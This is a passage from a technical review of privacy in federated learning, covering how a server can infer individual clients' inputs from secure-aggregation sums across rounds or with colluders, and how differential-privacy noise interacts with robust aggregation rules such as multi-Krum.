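*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a test of whether an attacker can tell whose medical data was used. Several institutions jointly compute a small set of patterns that summarises their donors' cells. The attacker measures how much of a donor's data these patterns fail to describe. This remainder tends to be smaller for donors whose data helped to produce the patterns, so the attacker guesses that donors with a small remainder took part. The test compares the patterns of each institution with the merged patterns that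 secure aggregation would reveal. Tests like this can find a leak, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

### Comparing sums across rounds

A server usually sees many sums, and different clients contribute to each. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the inputs 5, 9 and 20, which stay the same for three rounds. Clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, clients 2 and 3 in the second, and clients 1 and 3 in the third, so the sums are 14, 29 and 25. Although the protocol reveals only the sum in each round, the server can add the first and third sums and subtract the second to get 10, which is twice client 1's input.

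*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) proves that if the server selects a fixed fraction of N clients at random each round, N rounds are almost always enough to solve for every client's contribution. The proof assumes that contributions do not change between rounds. In practice they do, but less as training converges. In an experiment with 40 clients, 8 per round, the server used 40 rounds from late in training to estimate each client's local model. The average squared error was 0.17 per cent of the model's squared length.

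An error of 0.17 per cent in squared length is about 4 per cent in length, so the result is less precise than it sounds. Late in training, each client's model is also close to the global model, which the server already has. Guessing the global model might give a similar error, so the figure does not show how well the server could recover the updates, which are the small differences between each client's model and the global model.

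Other attacks need less information or recover less. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) uses records of how often each client took part to reconstruct who contributed to each sum. Pasquini and colleagues object that it works only if the server keeps sending the same model and clients keep using the same data. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) extracts a few features of each update instead of the whole vector, which makes membership inference more accurate.

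To prevent such comparisons, So and colleagues divide the clients into groups of T that always take part together or not at all. The server can then never isolate the sum of fewer than T clients. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 120 clients, 12 per round:

| Selection | Accuracy with similar data, % | Accuracy with uneven data, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random clients | 64.6 | 45.2 |
| Groups of 3 | 64.8 | 47.2 |
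| Groups of 6 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Groups of 12 | 55.7 | 37.7 |

Groups of up to six did not reduce accuracy, but groups of 12 did, because a single unavailable client keeps its whole group out of the round. A client that drops out after selection would break up its group unless the protocol also removed the other members' updates.

Robust rules conflict with this remedy because they must remove individual clients. If ten malicious clients are in ten different groups of six, excluding their groups also excludes fifty honest clients. In BREA, the server knows which updates multi-Krum selected, so it can compare sums even if all clients take part in every round. AlphaFL and SLVR make this harder by hiding which updates they accept.

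### When all clients but one collude

Suppose clients 1 and 3 collude with the server. The sum is 34, and subtracting their inputs, 5 and 20, leaves client 2's input, 9. The server obtained the same number by sending different models, without any colluding clients.

A threshold protocol usually provides no guarantee against this many colluders. But even a trusted party could not protect client 2, because the colluders can work out client 2's input from the output and their own inputs. The simulation-based definition of privacy therefore permits this disclosure, even though it leaves client 2 with no privacy.

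A robust rule may not help. If the protocol computes a median and the two colluders submit 0 and 100, the output is again 9.

The upper bound on leakage that Elkordy and colleagues derived weakens as the number of honest clients falls. One of its terms is (d*/2)·log₂(N/(N − 1)), where N is the number of honest clients who took part and d* is the number of independent directions in which their gradients vary. For d* = 1,000, this term is 37 bits with 20 honest clients and 500 bits with two. With one, it is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the leakage.

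### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits what the output reveals. Let M(x) be the output when one client submits x and the other inputs stay fixed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two possible updates x and x′ and any set E of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who considers two candidates equally likely beforehand can become at most 73 per cent certain of either.

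When the output is a sum, each client scales its update down, if necessary, to a length of at most 1. The protocol adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the sum. Any two candidates are at most 2 apart, so the noise alone keeps Δ at or below 2/σ, regardless of the number of parameters. With σ = 2, a server choosing between two candidates would be wrong at least 31 per cent of the time, even if it knew all the other updates.

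A simulation proof shows that the corrupted parties' view contains nothing useful beyond the permitted output, and differential privacy limits what that output reveals about any one client. Processing a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee, so a view that a simulator can produce from such an output has the same protection, up to a negligible difference.

A malicious server could leave out noise that it is supposed to add. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) combines secure aggregation with noise added centrally, and assumes a semi-honest server. In distributed differential privacy, as *Lotto* (2024) explains, each client adds an equal share of the noise before aggregation. The shares have to be whole numbers because the masks work modulo an integer, so *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with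 Secure Aggregation* (2021) uses a discrete version of the normal distribution.

Distributed noise also limits the model-inconsistency attack. Clients with altered models submit zeros plus their shares of the noise, so the server sees the target's update plus the full noise. The bound still holds because it makes no assumption about the other clients' updates. Pasquini and colleagues object that the server can still attribute whatever it learns to the target.

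Colluding clients can omit their shares of the noise or subtract them afterwards. If 100 clients are supposed to add noise with a total standard deviation of σ = 2 and 33 collude, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 1.64. The privacy theorem in *Dordis* (2022) therefore holds only while the number of colluding clients stays below a chosen limit. To be safe against 99 colluders, each client would have to add all the noise itself. If all 100 clients were honest, the noise in the sum would then have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2.

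### What noise costs a robust rule

For a model with a million parameters and σ = 2, the noise vector has length about 2,000. The sum of 100 updates has length at most 100, while the sum of a million updates can be far longer than the noise. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups of phones better than small groups of hospitals. The noise partly averages out over many rounds, but each round also reveals more, so longer training needs more noise per round. For this reason, *FPLIER* (2026), a method for biomedical data, relies on secure aggregation without noise and searches experimentally for settings that appear safe.

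Noise also hides malicious updates. If 100 clients each add a share of the noise in this example, each share has a length of about 200, whereas an honest update has a length of at most 1. A norm test on the noisy updates would have to accept lengths of around 200, so an attacker could send a poisoned update of that size. Testing the update separately from the noise would not help, because the attacker could submit the poisoned update as its noise. Hou and colleagues call robustness against manipulated updates under differential privacy an open problem.

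The protocol can avoid this by applying the robust rule to hidden, noise-free updates and adding noise only to the result. Giskard's root committee does this with its counts. Several servers could do the same if no server learns the total noise. Any intermediate results that the protocol reveals, such as BREA's distances, also need noise.

The amount of noise the result needs depends on the rule. In EIFFeL, a change to one client's update affects only whether that update passes and what it adds to the sum. With a norm bound of 1, the result changes by at most 2, as in an ordinary sum.

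One client can change which other updates multi-Krum selects. Suppose updates lie between 0 and 10, four clients send 0, three send 10, and multi-Krum selects two updates. For A = 1, each 0 scores 100 and each 10 scores 200, so it selects two zeros, which sum to 0. If one client changes its update from 0 to 10, the scores swap and the sum becomes 20. An ordinary sum would change by only 10, so multi-Krum needs twice as much noise here. With 13 selected updates, as in BREA's main experiment, it could need up to 13 times as much.
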